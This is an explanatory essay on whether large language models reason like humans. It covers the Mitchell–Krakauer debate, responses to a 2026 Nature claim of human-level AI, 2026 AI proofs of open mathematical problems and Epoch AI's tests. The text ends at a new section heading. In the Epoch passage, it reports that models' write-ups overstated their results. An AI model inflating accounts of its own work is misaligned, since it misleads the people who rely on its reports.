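# Do large language models reason like humans? Mitchell, Krakauer and the dispute over near-human intelligence

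## What Mitchell and Krakauer asked

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Over the past few years, these models have matched or beaten people on many tests of reasoning, and researchers disagree about what that shows. Some think the models now reason much as people do. Others think they reach the same answers in a different way, and that the difference becomes visible when the problems change.

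*The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) is a useful five-page introduction to the dispute. Melanie Mitchell is a computer scientist who also works in cognitive science. David Krakauer is an evolutionary theorist and the president of the Santa Fe Institute, the research centre in New Mexico where they both work. They wrote the paper together to survey a dispute among other people, not to argue with each other. Following that dispute requires a rough idea of how an LLM produces its answers.

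### From predicting words to writing out steps

Training starts with predicting the next word. Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) uses the example "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…". The model turns the words into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. "Deserved" and "expected" should get high probabilities, "grapes" and "apocalypse" very low ones. A separate program compares the output with the word that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters (the strengths of the connections in the network) to raise that word's probability. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters.

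Training reduces the average of $-\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ over the whole text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token $w_t$ that followed. If the model assigned "deserved" a probability of 0.25, its loss on that token is about 1.39 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5 the loss is 0.69. The formula has no term for truth or logic. Much of the dispute is over whether a network can get the loss very low without learning a good deal about the world that the text describes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a network which predicts text well enough is learning a model of the world.

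After this stage, a model only continues text. If you ask it a question, it may well reply with more questions, as if continuing a list of exam questions. So developers train it further on examples of instructions paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning. They also have people pick the best of several responses, and train the model to produce more like those. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a model of this sort.

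Reasoning models go through one more stage of training, in which developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model writes many attempts, the program marks each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the token sequences that ended in right answers more probable. After many problems, the model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, called a chain of thought, in which it tries an approach, checks it and sometimes drops it. In the simplest version of this method, the reward depends only on the final answer, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through bad steps earns the same reward as a sound one. This is one reason to be careful about reading a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer.

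The models of 2022 had no such stage. Users could get them to write out steps by asking, but Mitchell and Krakauer could fairly write that nobody had explicitly trained the models to reason. This stopped being true in 2024. John Pavlus recalls in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writers then commonly put "reasoning" in scare quotes when describing the new models. He thinks the quotation marks may look churlish after a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but he still finds the scientific interpretation far from settled. The 2023 paper is about weaker models than today's, so some of its factual claims are dated, though its questions are much less so.

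### The two camps

Mitchell and Krakauer submitted the paper in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published it the following March. They use the word "understanding" more often than "reasoning", which they treat as one of the things that understanding makes possible. They write that AI researchers broadly agreed that their systems did not understand anything in the way humans do, until LLMs divided the field a few years before the paper. Face recognition software, for example, did not understand that a face is part of a body, or what it means to "face" an unpleasant situation. Researchers took the systems' brittleness, meaning their unpredictable errors and poor generalisation, as evidence that they lacked understanding.

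On one side of the debate, Mitchell and Krakauer place researchers who hold that LLMs truly understand language and can reason in a general way, if not yet at a human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google became convinced after conversations with LaMDA, the company's dialogue system, that such systems "in a very real sense understand a wide range of concepts". A more theoretical argument starts from the idea that a concept's meaning comes from how it relates to other concepts, known as its conceptual role. On this view, much of what "uncle" means lies in its links to "brother", "parent" and "child", so a system that has all the links right has much of the meaning, even without any experience of uncles. This camp could also point out that models got steadily better as developers added parameters and text, and "Scale is all you need" became a slogan.

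The camp could also point to LLMs' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items for scoring and comparing models. Two standard benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, include tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, often equalled or surpassed people on these tasks.

The other side holds that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning, because the model has no experience of the world that language describes. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies. An LLM can use the word correctly, but can only connect it to other words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death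 of the universe. Another scholar in the survey thinks that intelligence and agency are the wrong categories, and that an LLM has more in common with a library or an encyclopedia than with a thinker.

The tickle example may suit the argument too well, because it is hard to see how anyone could get a sensation from text. It is much less obvious that understanding "prime number" or "therefore" requires a sensation, and the tests that set off the present dispute mostly involve concepts like these. An argument from missing experience can therefore be right about pain and still leave open how a model does a proof.

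This camp also thinks many people disagree with it because of the Eliza effect, the tendency to attribute understanding and agency to any machine with a hint of humanlike language. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built a simple chatbot, Eliza, and found that users believed it understood them. He wrote in 1966 that people credit whatever they are talking to with "all sorts of background knowledge, insights and reasoning ability" (quoted in Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*). The effect is a good reason to discount impressions from conversation, including Agüera y Arcas's, since fluent text would produce the same impressions whether or not the model understood anything. But it doesn't show that models lack understanding, and it isn't a reason to discount their results on a marked test.

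Mitchell and Krakauer report a different objection to the scored tests. The people who named the benchmarks called them tests of "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning", which implies that a high score requires comprehension or common sense. But a model may only need a shortcut, a regularity in the test items that gives the right answer without the ability in question. An earlier model, BERT, came close to human scores on a test of arguments partly because words such as "not" gave answers away. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that, at the scale of the newest models, any test may contain correlations subtle enough to allow a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. If that is right, no score, however high, can settle the matter in the models' favour, and sceptics need to explain what other evidence would count.

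### How researchers voted

Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the division with a poll reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). In May and June of that year, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of the respondents, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that some model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense".

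The PNAS paper gives the number of respondents as 480, which is how many people completed the survey, but the published percentages cover only the 327 who had recently co-authored at least two papers in the field's main venues, and leave out anyone who declined to take a side. The respondents were also not very representative. Americans made up 58% of them, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 61% of the Americans agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of the Europeans. The even split may partly reflect who answered. The statement was also about what could happen in principle, so respondents didn't have to say whether GPT-3 understood anything.

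In the same survey, agreement rose to 67% when the model in the statement could also learn from images and other data beyond text, so for a fair number of the doubters the problem was training only on text rather than the model itself. Only 36% agreed that text-only tests could, in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Many researchers apparently thought that a model might come to understand language but that text-only tests couldn't show it. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and told respondents to answer according to how they thought the field should use the word.

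In a later poll, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer and colleagues asked 303 researchers from several fields a blunter question, whether current LLM-based systems are intelligent, and 29% agreed. Among the respondents, 83% counted reasoning among their criteria for intelligence, and 59% thought current systems lacked it. The two polls differ in wording and population, so they do not show a trend, and both came before most of the reasoning models now in use.

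### Understanding as a compact causal model

Asking whether a machine understands as people do requires some account of how people understand. Mitchell and Krakauer admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition, but their working answer is that it rests on concepts, by which they mean internal mental models of things, situations and events, and of oneself. These models are useful because they include causes. Someone who knows what causes something can predict what will happen in a case nobody has described, see that an unfamiliar situation works like a familiar one, and say what would have happened if one circumstance had been different. They can also test their idea by intervening in the world, and explain it to others.

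The other half of Mitchell and Krakauer's account of understanding is compactness. Their example is planetary motion. Ptolemy could predict where the planets would appear by combining many circles. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton derived the motion from a short statement about gravity that also explains why the planets move as they do. On this view, human understanding needs little data and produces small models with clear causes. An LLM instead uses enormous amounts of data and billions of parameters that encode how words go together.

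Krakauer put the contrast more concretely in an interview that month, Nautilus' *Does GPT-4 Really Understand What We're Saying?* (2023). A person who is told that a trolley is rolling downhill towards a cat pictures the scene and may ask how steep or slippery the hill is, because the person understands the words through a simple physical model. Krakauer said GPT-4 had no such model to consult, though he allowed that one might be implicit in its training text. He also distinguished two kinds of understanding. The first is coordination, as when one person asks for the spoon and another passes it, and he said LLMs do this. The second, constructive understanding, is more demanding, as when someone learns calculus and then applies it to a problem the teacher never mentioned. He thought LLMs probably lacked this second kind.

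Taken literally, the calculus test makes that answer look out of date, because reasoning models now solve problems that no teacher had solved. The test cannot show whether they do so using anything like the little physical model.

The human half of the comparison is difficult too. The paper acknowledges that cognitive scientists disagree about how far concepts are innate, how much they depend on the body, and what language and culture contribute. The planetary example also makes human reasoning look better than it usually is. Europe took about fifteen centuries to get from Ptolemy to Newton, and most people who can say that gravity keeps the planets in their orbits could not derive an ellipse from it. If the standard is the best of human science, plenty of human reasoning also fails it.

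### The three closing questions

Near the end of the paper, Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to three questions. The first is whether it is a category error to say that LLMs understand, because this mistakes links between words for links between words and experience. If so, LLMs are not the kind of thing that can understand, and better ones will not be either. The second is whether the models, even without physical experience, form something like the rich concepts that people have, and whether larger models form better ones. The third is whether, if the models do not form such concepts, correlation on a vast scale could still produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or even forms of reasoning that people are incapable of. Mitchell and Krakauer also ask whether it would then still make sense to call the correlations "spurious" and the solutions "shortcuts", or whether this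 would be a new, nonhuman kind of understanding.

The three questions require different kinds of work. The charge of category error depends on what the word "understand" requires, so an experiment can hardly decide it. Whether models form humanlike concepts is a factual question about what happens inside them. The question about correlation depends partly on facts about how far the abilities go and partly on a choice about what to call the result.

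Mitchell and Krakauer do not answer these questions, but they lean towards doubting that LLMs understand as people do. They write that the LLMs of the time lacked, apart from "limited sparks", the abilities that causal concepts give people. They also think that AI has arguably already produced new modes of understanding. These will suit problems that call for huge stores of recorded knowledge, while human intelligence suits those where knowledge is scarce and causes are strong. They call for new benchmarks and ways of probing the mechanism behind an answer, because a psychological test that is a reliable proxy for a general ability in people may not be one for a machine trained on much of the internet.

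### Performance, process and generality

"Do LLMs reason like humans?" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides switch between them. The question can be whether models do as well as people on some set of problems (equal performance), whether they get their answers by similar means (similar process), or whether their ability extends as far as a person's, across subjects and into unfamiliar situations (equal generality).

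The three can vary independently. A pocket calculator outdoes any human at long division, but it works quite differently from a person with a pencil and can do nothing else. Krakauer's own comparison is with a car, which moves faster than a person on a flat road, though nobody would say it runs faster. One can also imagine, without contradiction, a machine that is as general as a person but works in an entirely unhuman way. A model that made typically human mistakes might resemble people in its process while scoring worse than they do.

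Much of the disagreement in the PNAS survey shrinks once the claims are sorted by the question they address. PaLM's benchmark results are about performance. The tickle example is about process, or about what is required for a word to mean anything. LeCun and Browning's forecast that a machine will never reach human intelligence through text alone could be about any of the three questions, so it is hard to say what would refute it. Evidence about one question can still bear on another. People care about process largely because it helps to predict generality. Someone who knows how a system gets its answers has a better idea of which new problems it will get wrong.

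Psychologists and linguists have an older distinction that helps here. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying ability. Mitchell explains it with students in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview from July 2026. One student can solve the problems but freezes in the exam, so the score understates the competence. Another has memorised a textbook problem with its solution and is lost when the teacher changes it slightly, so the score overstates it. Either can happen with a model. Competence in this sense is not the same as humanlike process, though. A model that copes with every variation has the ability, whatever its means. (The PNAS paper also uses the phrase "competence without comprehension", where "competence" is closer to what psychologists would call performance.)

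Mitchell now concedes a great deal about the performance of LLMs but remains sceptical about their generality. In the July interview she said she never would have dreamed that training on human language and images could get this far. She also called it creative when an AI solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős by joining two areas of mathematics in an unexpected way. But her essay in The Yale Review describes "jagged intelligence", which is excellent on some problems and bad on others that a person would consider similar. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that LLMs do not yet have the world models and the capacity for analogy needed to deal with novelty. She added that human generality is limited too, and comes more from living among other people than from individual minds.

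Mitchell is fairly firm that LLMs don't reason by a humanlike process, and that any internal models of the world they may have are unlike ours. She infers this mainly from how strange their errors are. This is reasonable evidence, since similar processes should fail in similar places, but it doesn't show what the models do instead. Mitchell acknowledges this and hopes that researchers who study the networks' internals will find out.

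## The argument that models already have human-level intelligence

Mitchell accepts that models perform well but doubts that their ability is as general as a person's. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen think it already is. *Nature* published their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, in February 2026 as a Comment, the journal's label for an opinion piece, with the subtitle "The evidence is clear".

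Their argument comes down to four steps:

1. A system has general intelligence if its abilities are broad and deep enough, where "enough" means roughly what people have.
2. General intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability.
3. People infer each other's intelligence from behaviour, and they should treat machines the same way.
4. The behaviour of current LLMs would be more than enough to convince anyone if it came from a person.

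### What they mean by general intelligence

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes them as saying that there is no "bright line" test for general intelligence. They rely instead on clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't, however good they are at sums.

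Under the second step, mistakes and gaps cannot by themselves disqualify a model, because no person knows everything, even in their own specialism. Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, mentions the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do this, and nobody thinks it makes them less intelligent.

In the same step, Chen and colleagues also say that an intelligent system need not work like a human mind. They therefore claim that LLMs equal humans in performance and generality, but do not claim that LLMs work in a similar way. They even call the intelligence of LLMs "alien". Someone could accept everything in the Comment and still believe that LLMs do not reason like humans.

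In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out a weakness in the definition. Chen and colleagues measure machines against human tasks, but call it anthropocentric bias when critics say that many human tasks involve a body. They could reply that moving about is not a cognitive task, but then much depends on which tasks count as cognitive. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post replying to the Comment, objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so models have it in one sense and lack it in another. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about performance, process and generality separately.

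### From behaviour to intelligence

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine has to pass for a person in a conversation by text. Researchers at the University of California San Diego found in March 2025 that people in such a test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues argued in February that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since hardly any human reaches it.

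The conversational evidence is the weakest, because people tend to attribute understanding to programs that converse with them (the Eliza effect). The expert tier is harder to dismiss. As Chen and colleagues say, people credit one another with general intelligence on much less evidence than an olympiad medal.

The step from behaviour to intelligence is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence without claiming that the evidence proves it. People conclude that a colleague is intelligent because that best explains how she answers questions, holds conversations and solves problems. They don't look inside her head to check that she understands. Chen and colleagues want people to reason about machines in the same way.

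But people judge a colleague by more than their conversations with her. They know from long experience that a person who can discuss a contract can usually also plan a journey, spot inconsistencies in a story and learn a new card game, so they can infer many of her abilities from the few they have seen. Nobody has such background knowledge about LLMs, and the unevenness that Mitchell calls jagged intelligence suggests that one ability predicts others less reliably in models. The same behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of generality when it comes from a model.

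### Their answers to standard objections

Chen and colleagues reply to several familiar objections, and their best reply is probably to the claim that intelligence requires a body. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not make him less intelligent. People would also call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, replies that serious critics care about bodies only because they think general intelligence requires taking in feedback from one's surroundings and adapting to it. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a model that turned out to have general intelligence without a body would refute it.

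Chen and colleagues concede that LLMs do not form their own goals or act unprompted. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. The comparison is fair for reasoning, since a person who speaks only when spoken to may reason perfectly well. It is less convincing for general intelligence, because people use much of theirs to decide what to do next, as when they run a project for months.

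Their answer on world models is weaker. They say a system has a world model if it can answer "what if" questions, such as whether a dropped glass would have survived on a softer floor. Mitchell and Krakauer also expect people to be able to answer such questions, but they think a compact causal model produces this ability. If correct answers are enough, a world model is just another kind of performance, and critics who wanted to know how the system gets its answers still don't know.

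In their Comment, Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs make errors by noting that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. A commenter on Daily Nous objects that a philosophy professor can usually identify the limits of her knowledge, whereas an LLM's mistakes are hard to predict. Another objection is that LLMs need vastly more data than a child does. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but if the rules changed, most people would bet on the faster learner, and generality is largely the ability to adapt to such changes. Some researchers go further and treat the ability to achieve more with fewer resources as the defining feature of intelligence.

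The most important objection here is that LLMs are "stochastic parrots" that recombine patterns from their training data without understanding anything. Critics usually infer that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. That prediction can be tested, although nobody has a test for understanding itself. The expert tier already provided evidence against the prediction in February, because each year's olympiad has newly written problems. However, these problems are new only in a limited way, since the people who set them already have a short solution and models can train on decades of similar problems.

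*Nature* printed a letter, "Statistical approximation is not general intelligence", in reply to the Comment. A similar idea came up several times in *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports. One commenter thought that LLMs interpolate well but break down completely when they extrapolate. If someone fits a curve to measurements taken between 0 and 30 degrees, reading off the value at 17 degrees is interpolation, and reading it off at 60 degrees is extrapolation, which is much riskier. The commenter gave original proofs as an example of extrapolation and saw no reason to expect LLMs to produce any.

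Another commenter doubted that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation still helps. The curve has one dimension, but an LLM's input has a great many, so a new input will nearly always lie outside the range of the training data in some direction. By that definition, almost everything an LLM does is extrapolation. But if "interpolation" means anything that builds on existing patterns, most of what people do is interpolation too, and it no longer follows that an interpolating system must fail on new problems.

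### Are people and LLMs comparable?

Several replies dispute the third step, that people should judge machines as they judge each other. In *AI and the human mind*, another letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to be compared by their outputs. In his view, only the human is a black box. Nobody fully knows how the human mind produces its behaviour, so no other explanation competes with intelligence. Engineers built LLMs, however, and he argues that their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction, already explains what they do. Showing that a machine was intelligent would therefore require evidence that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

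This argument conflates knowing how an LLM is built with knowing how it solves problems. Engineers know the training procedure and the arithmetic, but they mostly do not know what procedures the network has learned for tasks such as checking a proof. Bergen says in Johnson's article that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Token prediction is also an incomplete description of reasoning models, because their developers train them further on whether their answers are right.

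A bigger problem is that no computer could meet Vannacci's standard of evidence, because every output of a computer follows from its arithmetic. Yet he says that artificial general intelligence is not impossible in principle. People would also fail the standard if neuroscience could fully explain the brain. A complete account of which neurons fired while someone proved a theorem would explain every word she wrote, but it would be odd to conclude that she had not been reasoning. An explanation in terms of neurons or arithmetic can be true at the same time as one in terms of reasoning.

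The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the argument in the comments on Daily Nous. He begins with an old counterexample to behavioural definitions of intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could contain a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any test that a person takes at a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent.

This objection works against the definition, because the definition mentions only what a system can do. But the table is not a plausible explanation of how LLMs behave. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, possible messages of 100 tokens, compared with about $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. An LLM with hundreds of billions of parameters has to compute its replies to nearly all of those messages by some procedure. Maudlin knows that the table is impossibly large but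 says this doesn't matter, because he only wants to show that good outputs don't guarantee intelligence. Chen and colleagues, however, are looking for the best explanation of the outputs, which doesn't have to be guaranteed to be true.

Maudlin's other argument does bear on that inference. He says an inference to the best explanation should use all the available evidence, including where the behaviour came from. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but if she learned that people had been filling the shops with convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Likewise, requiring more evidence from a machine than from a person isn't bias when we know how differently the machine came about.

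A little probability shows how much this can matter. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the test-taker has the general ability, $M$ the hypothesis that it relies on memory of similar tests, and $E$ a high score. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(M\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid M)}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that anyone with real ability gets a high score 90% of the time. A student who relies on memory gets one only 1% of the time, because nobody can remember that many past papers. A high score therefore multiplies the odds that the student has real ability by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01). A model that has read most of the internet might get a high score from memory 60% of the time, in which case the same score multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Chen and colleagues are right that both cases call for the same kind of inference, but the same score can support very different conclusions.

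The formula also shows that better evidence would be a success that memory could hardly ever produce. But when asked whether good enough results could ever persuade him, Maudlin said that output alone could not.

Edward Feser, also a philosopher, thinks that inference to the best explanation is the wrong way to decide whether LLMs are intelligent. In Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, he compares LLMs to stage magicians. People know a magician's act is a trick because sleight of hand and illusion could not produce real magic however well they worked, not because a trick is the best explanation of the evidence. Feser defines intelligence as forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another. Computers, he says, can only simulate this because they respond to the physical form of symbols and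 never to their meaning.

The comparison is persuasive because everyone already agrees that sleight of hand isn't magic, but people disagree about whether training can give a network some grasp of meaning. Proofs also differ from magic tricks, because a magician who seems to saw a woman in half hasn't done it, while a machine that seems to prove a theorem has produced a proof if every step is valid. Feser could accept this and say that the machine still doesn't know what the proof means. Whether it does is a version of Mitchell and Krakauer's question about category errors, which no test result would settle.

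### The open problems of autumn 2026

Evidence from the autumn counted against the prediction that LLMs must fail on truly new problems. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the release covers about 9% of them. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the 372, 42% have a complete certificate in Lean, a language for proofs in which a program can check every step.

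One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed. The conjecture concerns optimisation problems that are too hard to solve exactly. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known efficient method always gets at least about 88% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient way to do it would also give efficient solutions to a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that many experts had doubted that the conjecture was true. The proof has a Lean certificate.

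The release also included a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function. This function starts as the sum $\zeta(s)=1+1/2^s+1/3^s+\dots$, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers $s$. The places where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip where the real part of $s$ is between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis says that they all lie on its centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that no zero has a real part above 7/8. As a result, the number of primes below $x$ differs from the predicted number by at most about $x^{7/8}$, compared with about $x^{1/2}$ if the full hypothesis is true. When $x$ is $10^{16}$, these limits are around a hundred trillion and a hundred million.

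Within weeks, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis together with internal Claude models, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The same analysis ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

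### What an open problem rules out

Contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in the training data, is always a possible explanation when a model does well on an ordinary test. It cannot explain how a model solved a previously unsolved problem, because there was no solution to memorise. The model might have picked up the right verdict from experts' expectations. Most complexity theorists, for instance, had long believed that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory (another statement proved in the October release). But the model also had to produce the proof, a long argument in which one bad step would invalidate everything that depends on it. Guessing would not produce a proof that Lean accepts, so $P(E\mid M)$ in the formula is close to zero.

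This assumes that the problem really was unsolved, which was not a safe assumption in early 2026. Paul Erdős left a very large number of problems, many of them obscure, and AI systems had begun to solve some. A commenter on Leiter Reports quotes a paper by researchers who had worked on such solutions and were careful not to oversell them. Several announced results turned out to be in the literature already. One problem had been answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed not to have noticed. The researchers thought the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions. An overlooked answer or an easy solution is not plausible for the Unique Games Conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis, on which specialists have spent whole careers.

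Only about a fifth of the models' new results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by brute force. A single X without property Y disproves a statement of the form "every X has property Y", and a fast machine can try a great many candidates. If most of the new results were of this kind, they would be better evidence of computing power than of reasoning. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, or 21%. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Constructing a counterexample can also take great ingenuity, so even the AI figures may overstate the share of brute force.

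The amount of computing used supports the same conclusion. Leech and colleagues estimate that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens. (The 7/8 result was an exception and probably took far more.) That is a lot of text by human standards but tiny compared with the number of possible proofs, so the model must have been choosing well which approaches to try.

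The strongest claim of the "parrot" camp, that LLMs can only fail on new problems, is false. The February prediction about original proofs proved wrong within the year. Chen and colleagues' argument is also stronger now, because it required models to reach only the expert tier, which they have since passed in mathematics.

### What it leaves open about process

A finished proof doesn't show how it was found. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier ones, and it would accept the same lines whether a person, an LLM or chance produced them. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, along with condensed summaries of the model's attempts, which it calls "reasoning traces", a name Leech and colleagues consider spurious. For the other results, only the paper is available. Human mathematicians also leave out their false starts when they publish, but other people can ask them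 how they found a proof, and know from experience what working on a problem is like.

The evidence in the papers is mixed. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object called a manifold with an object from another branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick, and two papers based on it, turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" to two almost unrelated problems. Here the model was recombining human ideas. Sauer also mentions a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them over and over, so recombination hardly sets the model apart from people.

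Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who worked on the conjecture for many years, had a different impression of the Unique Games proof. Aaronson, her husband, published the messages she sent him on the night of the release. Proofs in this area often depend on a code, a way of spreading information out so that a quick check can detect errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the model, instead of using the familiar long code or short code, had invented a "completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, which she called "alien craziness". She still suspects that there may be a proof using another code, which she finds natural. She also found the paper horribly written, with irrelevant citations and earlier results invoked without explanation of why they applied.

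Her reaction is weak evidence that the model's search differs from an expert's. The model did end up somewhere experts had not looked, but human mathematicians also surprise each other with strange constructions, and a proof can look alien because its author explains it badly. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. If people work through them and the ideas seem natural once explained well, the case for an alien process will look weaker.

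### Research without a checkable answer

The mathematical results are also narrow evidence for a claim about general intelligence. A conjecture is a precisely stated question, and a program can often check the answer. Developers train reasoning models on problems of this kind, so the models should do best on them. djbinder's ranking has the same bias, since a problem has to be precisely stated before hundreds of papers can cite it. Much of science and mathematics consists of deciding which questions are worth asking.

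Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran two tests that come closer to this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test of whether models could invent a new method for training AI. The researchers chose a recently published human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They gave the task to models that had never seen the paper describing it, let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, and compared the gains from the models' best ideas with those from the human method. If the human method raised a score by 20 points, for example, an idea that raised it by 3 points would count as 15%.

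That was the best result. According to Owen's full report (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15% and Claude Fable 5 reached 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

Part of this apparently striking contrast with the mathematics comes from how each set of results was selected. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the ones on which it made progress. Epoch set one problem, which it chose because some people had already succeeded at it. Nobody knows how many good human researchers would have found an equally good method with the same budget. Chen and colleagues would say, fairly, that most people with general intelligence could not have done it at all.

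The second test used ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Work can satisfy most of the criteria and still not be good enough to use. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

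The models' specific failures are more informative than the averages. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Hardly anyone would expect these faults in a person who could prove famous conjectures, so expectations based on people can be badly wrong for models. The models' performance in mathematics was a poor guide to their performance in research, a neighbouring kind of intellectual work.

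Whether this counts against Chen and colleagues depends on the standard. They require only what individual people have, and many intelligent people would also fall short of the standard for an Epoch employee. The business-school professor Ethan Mollick sets a higher standard, which is that an AI must be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the newest Claude model "almost" meets it. He thinks the model is still much worse than people at important parts of many tasks, but he no longer finds the gaps easy to describe because they are not simple errors anymore.

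## What a psychology test shows when a model takes it

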